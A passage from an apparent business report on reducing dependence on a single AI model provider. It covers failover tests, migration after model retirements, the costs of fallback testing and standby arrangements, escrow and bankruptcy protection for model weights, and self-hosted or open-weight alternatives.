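A model reached through an API keeps no record of earlier requests. Most applications send the whole conversation each time, but some let the provider store it and send only the newest message. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tests how much this choice matters, using 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. In each one, the user mentions a fact at the start, such as a preference for Thai food, talks about other things, and then asks the model to recall the fact. At that question, the test software simulates a failure at OpenAI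 and sends the request to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The five runs included 750 failovers. Claude gave the right answer in 744 of them when it received the full conversation and in none when it received only the last question. In the six failures with the full conversation, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date. Sending the full conversation added an average of 59 milliseconds to answers that took about six seconds.

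The zero is unsurprising, since no model could name a cuisine it had not been told about. Pandey and Singh present the version that drops the history as standard practice among gateways, but they also write that LiteLLM forwards the identical request, which normally includes the history. The result therefore matters mainly for applications that rely on the provider to store their conversations. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which sells a gateway that stores conversations. Their test used short, simple chats and models that are now old. Each chat had one failure, and none occurred in the middle of an answer.

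The problems they met while building the test are more useful to engineers. The gateway worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100 the share of correct answers fell to about 28%, because the software mixed up the conversations and sent Claude fragments of the wrong ones. Every request still appeared to succeed. In a real service, one customer's details could have appeared in another's chat.

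#### The retry storm

Pandey and Singh also tried Google's Gemini as a fallback, on a free account that allowed 15 requests a minute. All 100 conversations moved to it at once. Google accepted a few requests and rejected the rest, which were all sent again exactly two seconds later. A hundred requests every two seconds is 3,000 a minute, 200 times the limit, so the account never recovered and the gateway crashed.

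To fix this, Pandey and Singh doubled the wait after each failure and added a random fraction of a second to spread out the requests. This stops the retry storm but doesn't add capacity. At 15 a minute, even perfectly spaced requests from 100 conversations would take almost seven minutes. They left Gemini out of the final test, so their successful run shows that spaced retries work with a higher-capacity fallback but gives little evidence about a fallback with a low limit.

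#### Quality after the change

When one model takes over from another, recalling a fact is easier than continuing a piece of work. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues at the bank NatWest, 2026) reports tests in which one model conducted a conversation and another wrote the last answer. The baseline was the second model's score when it had written the whole conversation itself. On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, the effect of switching ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after GPT-5 nano, while GPT-5 nano did much better after Claude Sonnet 4.5. About a quarter of the 72 pairings showed a clear effect.

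Models seem to copy the habits they find in a conversation, good or bad. A customer can't infer from each model's separate scores how the fallback model will perform when it takes over a conversation. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the fallback before relying on it, and adding a short instruction at the handover if the results drop.

When one model takes over a half-finished programming task from another, whether it should receive the record of the earlier work depends on which model is stronger. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues at AWS, 2026) tested switching models partway through a task on 500 software repairs. On the tasks where the switch took place, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 61% and Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 79%. Opus solved only 69% when it took over from Haiku with the full record, at $1.61 a task, more than twice the cost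 of using Opus alone. It did better when given the edited files without the record. A weaker model taking over from a stronger one did better with the record.

Ganz and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same vendor, so the figures may differ for a switch between vendors. Still, a company whose fallback is weaker than its usual model should probably give it the full record. If the fallback is stronger, restarting the task may be cheaper and better.

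### What stays with the old provider

A gateway can forward only what the customer holds. Several things that make a model useful to a particular company sit in the provider's account:

| What the customer loses | Why it doesn't transfer | What to keep ready |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned model, which the provider has trained further on the customer's examples | The provider holds the weights | The training examples, and for important work a second model tuned on them |
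| Stored files, conversations and memory | Another vendor can't read the account | An up-to-date copy elsewhere |
| A search index made with the provider's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts | Two models' numbers are not comparable | The original texts, and time to index them again |
| Cached prompts, which the provider has already processed so that it needn't read them again | Each provider builds its own cache | A budget for higher charges and slower answers at first |
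| The vendor's own tools, such as its web search | They run on the vendor's servers | A substitute that works with any model |

Dependence can also spread into the software a model writes. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 20 programming tasks that needed an outside service available from several vendors, such as file storage or messaging. Ten of the models came from companies that sell these services or have close ties to one that does. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such ties and served as the comparison.

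Six of the ten models chose their own provider's products significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The gap grew to as much as 39.2 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the models worked as agents and wrote whole ten-file programs. When that model used a Google product in the first file, about 90% of its choices in later files with unrelated jobs were also Google products.

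Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the comparison models when writing single pieces of code, but more often when working as an agent. Catal and colleagues tested only Python and no Claude models, and they do not claim that any company intended its models to favour its own products. A model may do so because it knows its maker's documentation best.

The cause of the bias matters little to a customer planning to switch. A company that lets Gemini write its software may end up with Google's database and sign-in service as well as its model, and a gateway replaces only the model. Listing the alternatives in the instructions did not reliably reduce the bias. Naming the service to use helped more, since later files mostly followed the choice in the first one. The company should therefore choose its services before the agent starts.

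### What programmers did when providers retired models

Providers regularly withdraw old models, and each withdrawal forces thousands of customers to move. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, while OpenAI usually gives six months. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes programmers made in response and matched 5,139 of them to a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand and found that 62% were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the results.

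An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the model had shut down, and the typical one came 39 days late. Kim says the applications had started failing by then, but in the hand-checked sample only 40% of the late migrations were repairs to a live service. The rest were planned changes or tidying up. So roughly a third of all the migrations fixed something that had broken, which is still a lot given that the shutdown date was published.

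Longer notice seems to help. OpenAI gave one year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13% of migrations were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's retirements. But 97% were late for an OpenAI preview model with six months' notice. Moving off the Assistants API also required a rewrite, which may have made people plan. Popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones, and projects that had been through one retirement migrated no earlier the next time.

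In about 8% of the real migrations, the application had hidden the error. One program for identifying dogs answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A fallback like this is worse than an error message because nobody knows to start the exit plan.

The work involved depended on what the application did:

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and reads answers | 2 | 6 |
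| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches the company's own documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

These figures count code but not testing, so they understate the effort. They also mostly cover moves to a newer model from the same vendor. Of the migrations that named a destination, only 8% went to another provider, and a further 16% added a second provider alongside the first. A customer that has fallen out with its provider can't take the easy route of moving to that provider's newer model, as most of these programmers did.

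In 94% of cases the programmers had to edit source code, usually because they had written the model's name into it. Keeping the name in a settings file is an easy improvement. Kim also concludes that code which already used a gateway or similar layer needed smaller fixes but didn't get them earlier. The timing was indeed similar, with 70% of those fixes late compared with 72% of the others, but the data don't clearly show that the fixes were smaller. The median fix added 20 lines with such a layer and 8 without, perhaps because larger projects are more likely to have one.

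#### A company that tested before it moved

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had a question-answering service running 5.3 million chats a month on Claude 3 Haiku when that model neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a successor. It first ruled out many models through internal checks on bias, licences, cost and where the data would be processed, then tested the remaining eleven. OpenAI's two open-weight models could not keep to the output format that Verint's software required, three others did not clearly match the old model's accuracy, and another was too slow.

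Verint chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests with files, expecting equal or better quality at a lower cost. Its tests used only a few hundred questions, and the company had time to run them. A customer that starts looking on the day it loses its provider may find that its preferred model fails a licence check or can't produce the right format.

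### Choosing a fallback and reading its test results

Public benchmark scores can narrow the choice of a replacement model. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combines 452 public benchmarks for 288 models into scores for 38 areas of banking. The method rates models much as chess players are rated, treating each benchmark as a set of matches between them, and rescales the results so that the average model has 50 points and one standard deviation is ten points. Hudson proposes choosing the best-scoring model from a different provider as the fallback and using the gap between its score and the current model's to estimate how much performance a failover would lose.

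If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with 70 points ranks about 7th of the 288. A fallback with 68 points would rank about 10th, and one with 60 points about 46th. But the bank can't work out from the gap in points how many more loan letters would contain a mistake. Hudson's method counts only which model won each match, and many of the scores come from the models' own makers. Few public benchmarks cover banking rules, and Hudson did not carry out a failover. The scores are useful for choosing three or four models to test.

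A customer can use its own acceptance tests to estimate how often a fallback model will make mistakes. For example, a hypothetical retailer uses a model to process 40,000 customer emails a day. The model finds the order number and decides whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or an answer. The retailer tests its fallback on 300 old emails, and it gets 12 wrong, or 4%. At that rate, the fallback would mishandle 1,600 emails a day.

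With 12 failures in 300 test emails, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 2.3% and 6.9%, or about 900 to 2,700 failures a day. Testing four times as many emails would roughly halve the width of that range.

The retailer also needs to know which emails its usual model gets wrong. Suppose that model fails 9 of the 300, and 4 of those are among the fallback's 12. The fallback would make only 400 more mistakes a day overall, but it would get about 1,070 emails a day wrong that the usual model handles correctly, and staff would not be watching for those mistakes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same effect between versions of GPT. They asked each version 900 questions 50 times. GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three of their tests, yet it became reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions about following instructions. Models from two different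 vendors probably differ more than these two versions do.

The staff time needed to handle the 4% depends on whether software can detect the mistakes. If the wrong order numbers don't exist in the retailer's records, the software can pass those 1,600 emails to staff. At three minutes each, that takes 80 hours a day, or about 11 people. If the mistakes look like normal answers, staff would have to read all 40,000 emails, which would take about 270 people.

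Most companies would look for a pattern first. Perhaps all 12 failures are among the 15 test emails that mention more than one order. If such emails also make up 5% of the traffic, the retailer can send 2,000 emails a day to about 13 staff and leave the other 38,000 to the fallback. Even with no failures in the other 285 tests, the fallback's error rate on those 38,000 could be up to about 1%, or 400 emails a day.

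The length of the disruption also matters. During an outage like Claude's on 3 September, which lasted almost three hours, the fallback would make about 200 mistakes, and the retailer might do better to let the emails wait. Over the six weeks that Windsurf went without direct access to Claude, it would make 67,000. A fallback that is good enough for a week can therefore be unacceptable as a replacement. The home insurer, which treats more than 3% wrong policy numbers as a failure of the service, could not use it at all without extra checks.

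### What a standby costs

A customer can run two vendors all the time, keep a second on standby and test it, or open an account with a second vendor without testing its model. The figures below are estimates for the retailer, assuming it pays 2 cents an email, or $292,000 a year, and $800 for a day of an engineer's time. The recovery times are judgements based on the cases and experiments.

| Arrangement | Extra cost a year | Time to recover | Main weakness |
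|---|---|---|---|
| Two vendors at once, with half the work each | About $48,000 for 60 days of engineering, plus any lost volume discount | Seconds to minutes | The remaining vendor must take twice its usual load at once |
| Tested standby | About $21,000: 20 days of engineering, 300 test emails a day and a copy of 1% of live emails | Minutes to a few hours | Capacity may be short on the day |
| Untested standby | Almost nothing | Days for simple prompts, months for agents or tuned models | Nobody knows its error rate |

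The tested standby is the best value for the retailer. Handling every email by hand would cost $50,000 a day at $25 an hour, if the retailer could find the people, so the standby pays for itself if it prevents about half a day of this each year. Running both vendors at once costs more than twice as much as the standby and saves at most a few hours per failure. The extra cost would be worth it for fraud checks on card payments, where a few hours is far too long.

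The untested standby is cheap only until the customer needs it, as the Pentagon found when it had to replace Claude.

Using two vendors can cost less than using one. In PayPal's system, DeepSeek's model answers simple requests alone and drafts answers to harder ones, which Claude Opus then checks. Over 125 requests, this cost 45.8% less than using Opus for everything. But the system doesn't provide a fallback, because requests that involve tools still go only to Opus. Wu and colleagues say these make up 70–80% of the turns in a typical programming session, so most of the work would stop if Opus went down. Customers with a similar arrangement should check whether each vendor's model can do the job alone.

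### The case against keeping a second vendor

#### Twice the security review

A second provider means another contract, another security assessment and another company that sees the customer's data. Hudson says any fallback would need its own operational, security, legal and risk review, and that regulated firms already struggle to review every model they would like to test. These burdens are a strong reason not to keep a second vendor for every use. For important services, it makes sense to do the review early, because firms can't shorten it much in an emergency.

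Buying the second model through a cloud company that the customer has already approved can shorten the review. Both models then depend on that company, but this may be acceptable for a service that can be down for a day or two.

#### Prompts that suit neither model

Engineers spend weeks adjusting their instructions to one model, and some worry that instructions written for two will be mediocre on both. The evidence on how well instructions tuned for one model work on others is mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that such instructions lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average in a test of whether one statement follows from another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), they raised the score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16.

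Verint's experience is closer to ordinary business use. The instructions written for Claude 3 Haiku worked well on the new models, and neither manual changes nor automatic tools clearly improved them. It makes sense to start with the existing instructions, fix whatever fails the acceptance tests, and keep a separate version only where a fix worsens the usual model's results. Qwen3-32B, for instance, needed only a few examples of the correct format.

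#### Everyone moves to the same place

When a large provider fails, its customers turn to the same few rivals, as many of OpenAI's did in November 2023. Suppose one provider handles half of all requests and two others handle a quarter each. If the large one stops, each rival's load rises by 20% if a fifth of the work moves, split evenly, and doubles if all of it does. Few companies keep enough spare chips to handle double the load, so the rivals would reject some requests, probably from new and small accounts first.

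Customers usually solve this by reserving capacity, which means paying a provider or cloud company to set aside enough computing for a certain number of requests a minute, whether or not they use them. The retailer should reserve enough for its busiest hour. If 10% of its emails arrive then, it needs 67 requests a minute to keep up. If it also loses two hours at that rate before it switches, 8,000 emails will be waiting. With 100 requests a minute reserved, it would clear them in about four hours, but with 67 the queue would not shrink until the evening.

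Paying for that all year may cost more than the rest of the standby combined. The retailer could reserve only enough for refunds and replacements, and let general questions wait.

Reserved capacity with a standby provider protects an organisation when many customers switch at once, and the contract should bar the provider from giving that capacity to others in a shortage. The reservation doesn't help if the provider has an outage, the government orders it to withdraw the model, or the provider decides to stop serving the customer, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. It may end when the provider retires the model, and it doesn't improve the fallback model's answers.

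## Escrow and access to model weights

A customer with a copy of its provider's model, and the right and means to run it, could keep working if the provider failed or cut off access. Microsoft has negotiated something close to this with OpenAI, but hardly any other customer has. Escrow, a common protection against the failure of a software supplier, does not yet cover frontier models.

### What Microsoft can do without OpenAI

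On the day OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, told customers that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need". In a podcast with the journalist Kara Swisher, quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft confident of its AI setup, CEO says, not reliant on OpenAI*, he said that no Microsoft customer should worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation" as well as the people, computing power and data.

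Nadella was trying to calm customers, but his two promises were not equally reliable. Microsoft could very likely have kept serving the existing models, but developing successors would have been harder without OpenAI's researchers. Outsiders could not check the contract, but SiliconANGLE's *The OpenAI meltdown* (2023) judged that Microsoft could build its own products from OpenAI's technology and that the deal "likely" protected it if OpenAI became insolvent.

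In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. It also got access to the weights, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as retold in 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Some OpenAI colleagues of Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had received more access than Altman had told them. They worried that OpenAI would struggle to stop Microsoft from using a model that turned out to be unsafe. Once a customer has the weights, the provider can no longer switch the model off, which is why customers want them and why a provider's safety staff may not want to hand them over.

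#### The current terms

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026. The announcements (Microsoft, 2025; Microsoft, 2026) give the main terms but do not include the contract.

| What Microsoft may use | Until | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products | 2032 | Not exclusive since April 2026; safety guardrails apply to models released after artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
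| Model weights, model designs, and the code for running and tuning models | No separate date announced, so probably 2032 | |
| Confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use | 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms AGI | |
| Consumer devices | No rights | |

AGI roughly means an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Before the restructuring, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, which Fortune (2025) describes as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. An independent panel now has to verify the claim, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products either way. The 2025 terms also limit how much computing Microsoft may use if it builds AGI from OpenAI's technology before anyone has declared AGI. The April 2026 announcement does not mention research methods, so the end date of Microsoft's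 rights to them may have changed.

The research row matters more now that OpenAI staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Even Microsoft, OpenAI's most privileged customer, has a firm claim only to what OpenAI turns into a product. A model that OpenAI never sells would probably count as research, so Microsoft could lose its rights to it two years or more before its main licence expires.

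Microsoft uses these rights. On its April 2026 earnings call, it said it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their cost. Three months later, it reported that its own Maia 200 chips were running OpenAI's models, so it would not have to learn how to run them on its own hardware in an emergency.

Azure customers benefit indirectly from Microsoft's licence. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft could go on serving them the existing models, probably until 2032. However, customers have no claim on the weights, and the licence does not protect them from Microsoft's decisions or from an order like the one that removed Fable 5 from every cloud in June 2026.

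### Why other customers don't get the weights

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune, and it supplied computing power that OpenAI could not easily have found elsewhere. A bank that spends $5 million a year on an API has nothing comparable to offer.

The provider also has more to lose than a normal software company. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the finished product without paying for the training, and the provider cannot take the copy back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes developers' commitments to information security as one protection against severe risks. Giving customers the weights would undercut those commitments unless each customer could guard them as well as the developer does.

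Governments with secret networks are the main exception, because those networks have no connection to the provider's servers. OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories share, and its o3 model was running there by August 2025 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Claude reached the Pentagon in a similar way, and Anthropic could not switch off the installed copies. Los Alamos did not say whether it may keep using o3 if OpenAI ends the agreement. A laboratory with the model on its own machine cannot suddenly lose it by accident, but it may still lose the legal right to use it.

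### How software escrow works

Escrow firms have protected buyers of ordinary software for decades. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells the service, describes the standard arrangement. Suppose the hypothetical home insurer wants protection in case the small company behind its website assistant fails:

1. **Contract.** The insurer, the vendor and an escrow agent sign an agreement that lists what the vendor must deposit, when the agent may release it and what the insurer may then do with it.
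2. **Deposit.** The vendor uploads the source code, the instructions for building the program, backups of the insurer's data and the passwords to the cloud accounts. Software can copy new versions automatically every day.
3. **Verification.** The agent checks the deposit. The cheapest check only establishes that the files open and contain no viruses. In a full test, engineers build a working copy without the vendor's help.
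4. **Release.** The insurer reports that one of the agreed conditions has occurred. The agent tells the vendor and gives it time to object. If the vendor disputes the claim, the parties go through the procedure in the contract, often arbitration.
5. **Use.** The insurer may run and repair the assistant for its own business. It does not own the software and may not sell it.

Escode's usual release conditions are insolvency, an end to support, a serious breach of contract that the vendor doesn't fix, a sale to an owner who won't honour the same protection, and failure to keep the deposit up to date. An agreement costs £750 to £1,250 to set up and £1,400 to £1,850 a year to maintain, or £2,150 to £3,100 in the first year. Verification costs a further £1,500 to more than £15,000.

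Anand argues in *Source Code Escrow Clause* that escrow is worth having only if the release conditions trigger when the customer needs them to and someone has checked that the deposit is complete and will build. Builder.ai's customers, who could not get their code out of the insolvent company, would have been much better off with a tested deposit.

#### Escrow products for AI

Escrow firms now offer escrow for AI systems. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* starts at $599 a month, plus a $499 setup fee, and covers models, settings, prompts, agents and automated workflows. For customers who pay $1,019 a month, the company will try to rebuild the system up to four times a year. For a higher price, it also keeps a failed vendor's hosting running for an agreed period.

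These escrow products don't cover the weights of frontier models. Codekeeper tells prospective customers that they can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider, but can deposit what they built around it and any tuned models they own. Escode recommends depositing the keys to the underlying model when a product is built on another company's AI, but a key is useless if the company that issued it has cancelled the account. No frontier provider has announced an agreement to place its weights in escrow for ordinary customers.

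AI escrow can still help with the third route to a model, which is software bought from another vendor. If the assistant's maker failed while its model provider was still operating, the insurer could take the code and prompts from escrow, enter its own API key and restart the assistant. If the model provider failed instead, the insurer could reuse the prompts from escrow, but it would need another model and a new round of acceptance tests.

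The insurer shouldn't rely on escrow for its claims letters, because the backlog becomes unacceptable after four working days. If the agreement gave the vendor ten working days to object, the insurer would not receive any files in time. Escrow is better suited to preserving something that would take months to rebuild than to restoring a service within days.

### What American bankruptcy law protects

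A company in an American bankruptcy can choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep. If it rejects a contract, the other side normally stops getting what it paid for and joins the unsecured creditors. In *Public Law 100-506* (1988), Congress made an exception for licensees of intellectual property, such as patents, copyrighted works and trade secrets, by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

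Under 365(n), a licensee whose contract has been rejected can treat it as ended, or keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy for the rest of the term and any extension the contract entitles it to. If it keeps them, it must keep paying royalties in full, without deducting money the bankrupt company owes it. If the licensee asks in writing, the trustee must hand over the licensed material if the licence or a related escrow agreement provides for that, and must not stop the licensee from getting it from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

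The licensee does not get updates, repairs or support, because the law excludes any right to make the company perform its other duties. Lawyers who draft these contracts warn of several further traps:

- The licence must already exist when the bankruptcy begins. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009) warns that a licence that springs into being only on bankruptcy will probably be unenforceable. An escrow agreement should therefore grant the right to use the material at once and delay only its delivery.
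- Section 365(n) applies only in American cases. It would have done nothing for a customer of UKCloud.
- The price should separate the licence from the services. Mayer Brown's *Protecting Against Licensor Bankruptcy in Service and License Agreements Utilizing Section 365n* (2021) points out that a licensee may otherwise have to pay for everything and receive only the licence. A customer who pays $60,000 a year for a model and its support, of which support is really worth $40,000, could end up paying three times too much.

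#### Why an API customer may get nothing

*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, says the section probably covers a licence to weights that the developer has kept secret, because it covers trade secrets. A contract for access to a service may not be covered. No court seems to have settled the point for AI, and the American case of Builder.ai's parent company was mostly about alleged fraud.

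Online software raises the same question, because subscribers connect to the seller's copy instead of having one on their own computers. Frost Brown Todd's *Maximizing Bankruptcy Protection in Software and SaaS Agreements* finds that neither the Bankruptcy Code nor the controlling cases settle whether such a subscription is a licence. It suggests writing the contract expressly as a licence to intellectual property and backing it with an escrow agreement.

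That drafting may help a customer of a small software vendor, but it does little for an API customer. If a judge accepted that the insurer's API contract was a licence, the insurer would keep the right to send letters to the model, but the trustee would have no duty to run the servers that process them. The insurer would have no weights to run itself, so it would have to rely on the trustee's willingness to keep trading.

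Microsoft would be in a far stronger position if OpenAI went bankrupt in the United States. It has a current licence and already holds the copies, and it could probably use section 365(n) to keep both until 2032, losing only OpenAI's future work.

### What running a frontier model takes

To use a model's weights, an organisation must load them into the memory of specialised chips. Providers don't publish the size of most frontier models, but a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) is a reasonable figure for planning. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has about that many, according to Digital Applied (2026). It uses only about 35 billion of them for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculation needed, but all of them must stay in memory because the next piece may need a different 35 billion.

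At one byte for each parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight chips of 141 GB each, such as Nvidia's H200, has 1,128 GB. The weights fit, with 128 GB to spare:

| Precision | Size of the weights | Servers needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes per parameter | 2,000 GB | 2 | 256 GB |
| 1 byte | 1,000 GB | 1 | 128 GB |
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 1 | 628 GB |

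Storing each weight less precisely saves memory but can make the answers worse, so a customer who does this to fit a model onto fewer chips has to repeat its acceptance tests.

The memory left over limits how many requests the server can handle at once, because the model needs working memory for the text of each request. If a short email takes an assumed 2 GB, though the figure varies widely between models, 128 GB is enough for at most 64 emails at a time. The hypothetical retailer with 40,000 emails a day receives 67 a minute at its busiest. If each takes six seconds, only about seven are in progress at once, so one server is enough. Programmers whose AI agents read whole folders of code might need 40 GB each, so the same server could handle only three of them at once.

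#### Money and people

If a server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, it costs $100,000 a year before electricity. The retailer would want two, in case one broke, at $200,000 a year, which is less than the $292,000 it pays for its API. For the home insurer, even one server would cost more than 20 times the roughly $4,400 a year it spends on reading letters.

Staff could cost more than the machines. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least five people. At the $800 a day assumed for the retailer's engineers, and 220 working days a year, five people cost $880,000 a year. A service that runs only in office hours, or can wait until morning for a repair, costs far less to staff.

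#### Software and safeguards

The customer also needs software that spreads the model over eight chips, queues the requests and returns the answers. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI lists the code for running models and the code for tuning them separately from the weights, which is a good guide to what a customer should ask for. Free programs can run most open-weight models, but a closed model may have an unusual design that only its developer's software supports.

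Many protections are also separate from the weights. Someone who had Fable 5's weights but not the classifier that screens its requests would have a more dangerous model than the one Anthropic sells. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) lists the responsibilities a company takes on when it runs a model itself, including access controls, monitoring, filters for inappropriate content, and fixing security flaws. An assistant that talks to the public needs all of these as soon as it goes live, while an internal tool that reads letters needs only some.

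Most customers could not use a deposit that contained only the model weights. A usable deposit would also include the serving software, the filters, a list of the required hardware and a record of a successful test on machines the developer does not control. The customer would still have to find the machines, perhaps when many other customers also wanted them.

### The case against depositing frontier weights

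Theft is the most serious objection to escrow, since every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target. An escrow agent could encrypt the deposit and split the key between several people, but it would have to reassemble the key to release the weights, and the customers who received them might guard them badly. Providers are right to refuse to send copies to dozens of companies.

It may be better to avoid making new copies of the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already serve frontier models from their own data centres, so a provider could agree to let them keep serving its customers for, say, six months after it becomes insolvent. Most customers need only this period of service. The cloud companies would have to agree to a price in advance, and the arrangement would not cover a dispute between the provider and a particular customer.

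Some companies use the word "escrow" for something else. In May 2026 the messaging company Slack described running outside developers' models in an "escrow" section of a cloud (summarised in sysdesign-wiki's *Escrow VPC for LLM serving*). The customer controls the environment but cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot read the customer's data. This addresses theft and privacy, but the customer still has no copy it could use against the developer's wishes.

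Age is a weaker objection, because a model that reads policy numbers correctly in June will still do so in December. A deposited model falls behind its rivals, as the judges in Anthropic's case stressed, and receives no corrections when people find new ways to misuse it, but it is good enough for the insurer to use until it moves to the next supplier.

The hardest problem is that the usual release conditions do not match the ways customers have lost access. An insolvency clause would not have applied to Inflection AI, which lost its leaders but stayed solvent. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* suggests extra conditions for AI, including the retirement of a model without enough notice, price rises above an agreed level, and lasting declines in quality. These fit the real cases better, but frontier providers are very unlikely to agree to them because they retire models several times a year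 and would have to release weights each time.

None of these lists includes a government order, the event that removed Fable 5 worldwide in a single evening. Adding one to the contract might not help, because an escrow agent covered by American law would also have to obey the order, and handing over the weights would probably count as an export. An agent in New York could therefore commit a crime by releasing the weights to a German customer, even if the release clause were perfectly drafted. Storing the deposit in Germany beforehand would avoid that later export, but the provider would need a licence to send the weights there if the rules required one at the time.

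### Models the customer can run itself

A customer worried about a government order or a hostile provider therefore needs a model that can run without the provider's cooperation. Two kinds are on sale or free to download.

#### A provider's model on the customer's machines

Mistral, a French developer, is the main example outside secret government networks. In July 2026 Microsoft announced a partnership that lets customers run Mistral's models in its public cloud, in environments they control, and in environments fully disconnected from the internet. A hospital with a disconnected copy could keep using it if Mistral's servers went down. Its right to use the copy would still depend on the licence, so it should ask whether the licence survives a sale, an insolvency or a dispute over terms, and whether the software has to contact Mistral periodically to keep working.

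Customers who license a model's weights do not always hold them. In November 2026 Microsoft offered companies licences to the weights of its MAI models, which they can adapt with their own data. The companies may run the models only in Azure (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*), and Microsoft does not publish the weights (Maldonado, 2026, *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*). Customers get a model that fits their work better, but they become more dependent on Microsoft because they cannot move the adapted model to another cloud.

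Michael Pelosi, who runs the Canadian business of the developer Cohere, argues for more control than that. He told a Toronto audience in September 2026 that sovereignty means your organisation has access to the "off switch" and "no one else" does (Dunham 2026, *The case for keeping your AI options open*). Cohere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains when customers worry about them. Pelosi also acknowledged a reason to stay with closed models, saying that some of Cohere's own teams use them to avoid thinking about indemnity, the supplier's promise to cover legal claims.

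#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model comes closest to giving customers what escrow is meant to provide. The customer can download and test it today and keep the copy whatever happens to the developer, without having to prove to an escrow agent that a release condition has been met.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap matters little for much office work. If the insurer was satisfied with the frontier model it used last year, a current open-weight model can probably do the same job, though the insurer would have to run its 300 test letters to confirm this. Such a model can also be much smaller. Qwen3-32B, Verint's main replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, needs 32 GB at one byte per parameter and fits on one of the eight chips in the server described above. The gap matters far more for long programming tasks, scientific work and anything else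 that was already near the limit of what the best closed model could do.

Cooley's guide warns that open-weight models can come with licence conditions. Some licences limit commercial use or the number of users, or forbid customers to train a competing model with the output. The developer usually offers no indemnity if the model produces something harmful or copies protected work. Many hosted services do, so a company that switches to its own copy in an emergency may lose that protection immediately, and its lawyers should read the licence in advance.

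The best of these models are also Chinese. A company that runs one on its own machines sends no data to China, which removes the most common worry. But developers may have trained the model to avoid or slant certain topics, a hidden flaw in the weights would be hard to find, and a government could forbid its contractors to use the model, much as the Pentagon forbade Claude. Cooley notes that governments have begun to look at where models come from, and advises companies to investigate a model's foreign origin before adopting it but not to reject the model for that reason. That is sound advice for the insurer, but a defence contractor should probably choose something else, because a new rule could ban its fallback just when it was needed.

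Companies in other countries also publish models. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under the Apache licence, according to MSDynamicsWorld's *Azure Updates* (2025). This standard open-source licence allows commercial use and does not expire. OpenAI has published two open-weight models, though both failed Verint's tests. More may follow, since Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and more than 20 other companies have signed a letter urging American developers to support open weights. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* describes the letter as a sales pitch for Microsoft's cloud. Customers can run the models anywhere, so the motive makes little difference to them.

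| Arrangement | If the provider fails or cuts the customer off | If a government orders the model withdrawn | What the customer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| API contract | The service stops, unless a cloud company carries on | The service stops | Nothing |
| Escrow of a vendor's product | The customer can rebuild the product, but not the model beneath it | No help | Engineers, hosting and a working model |
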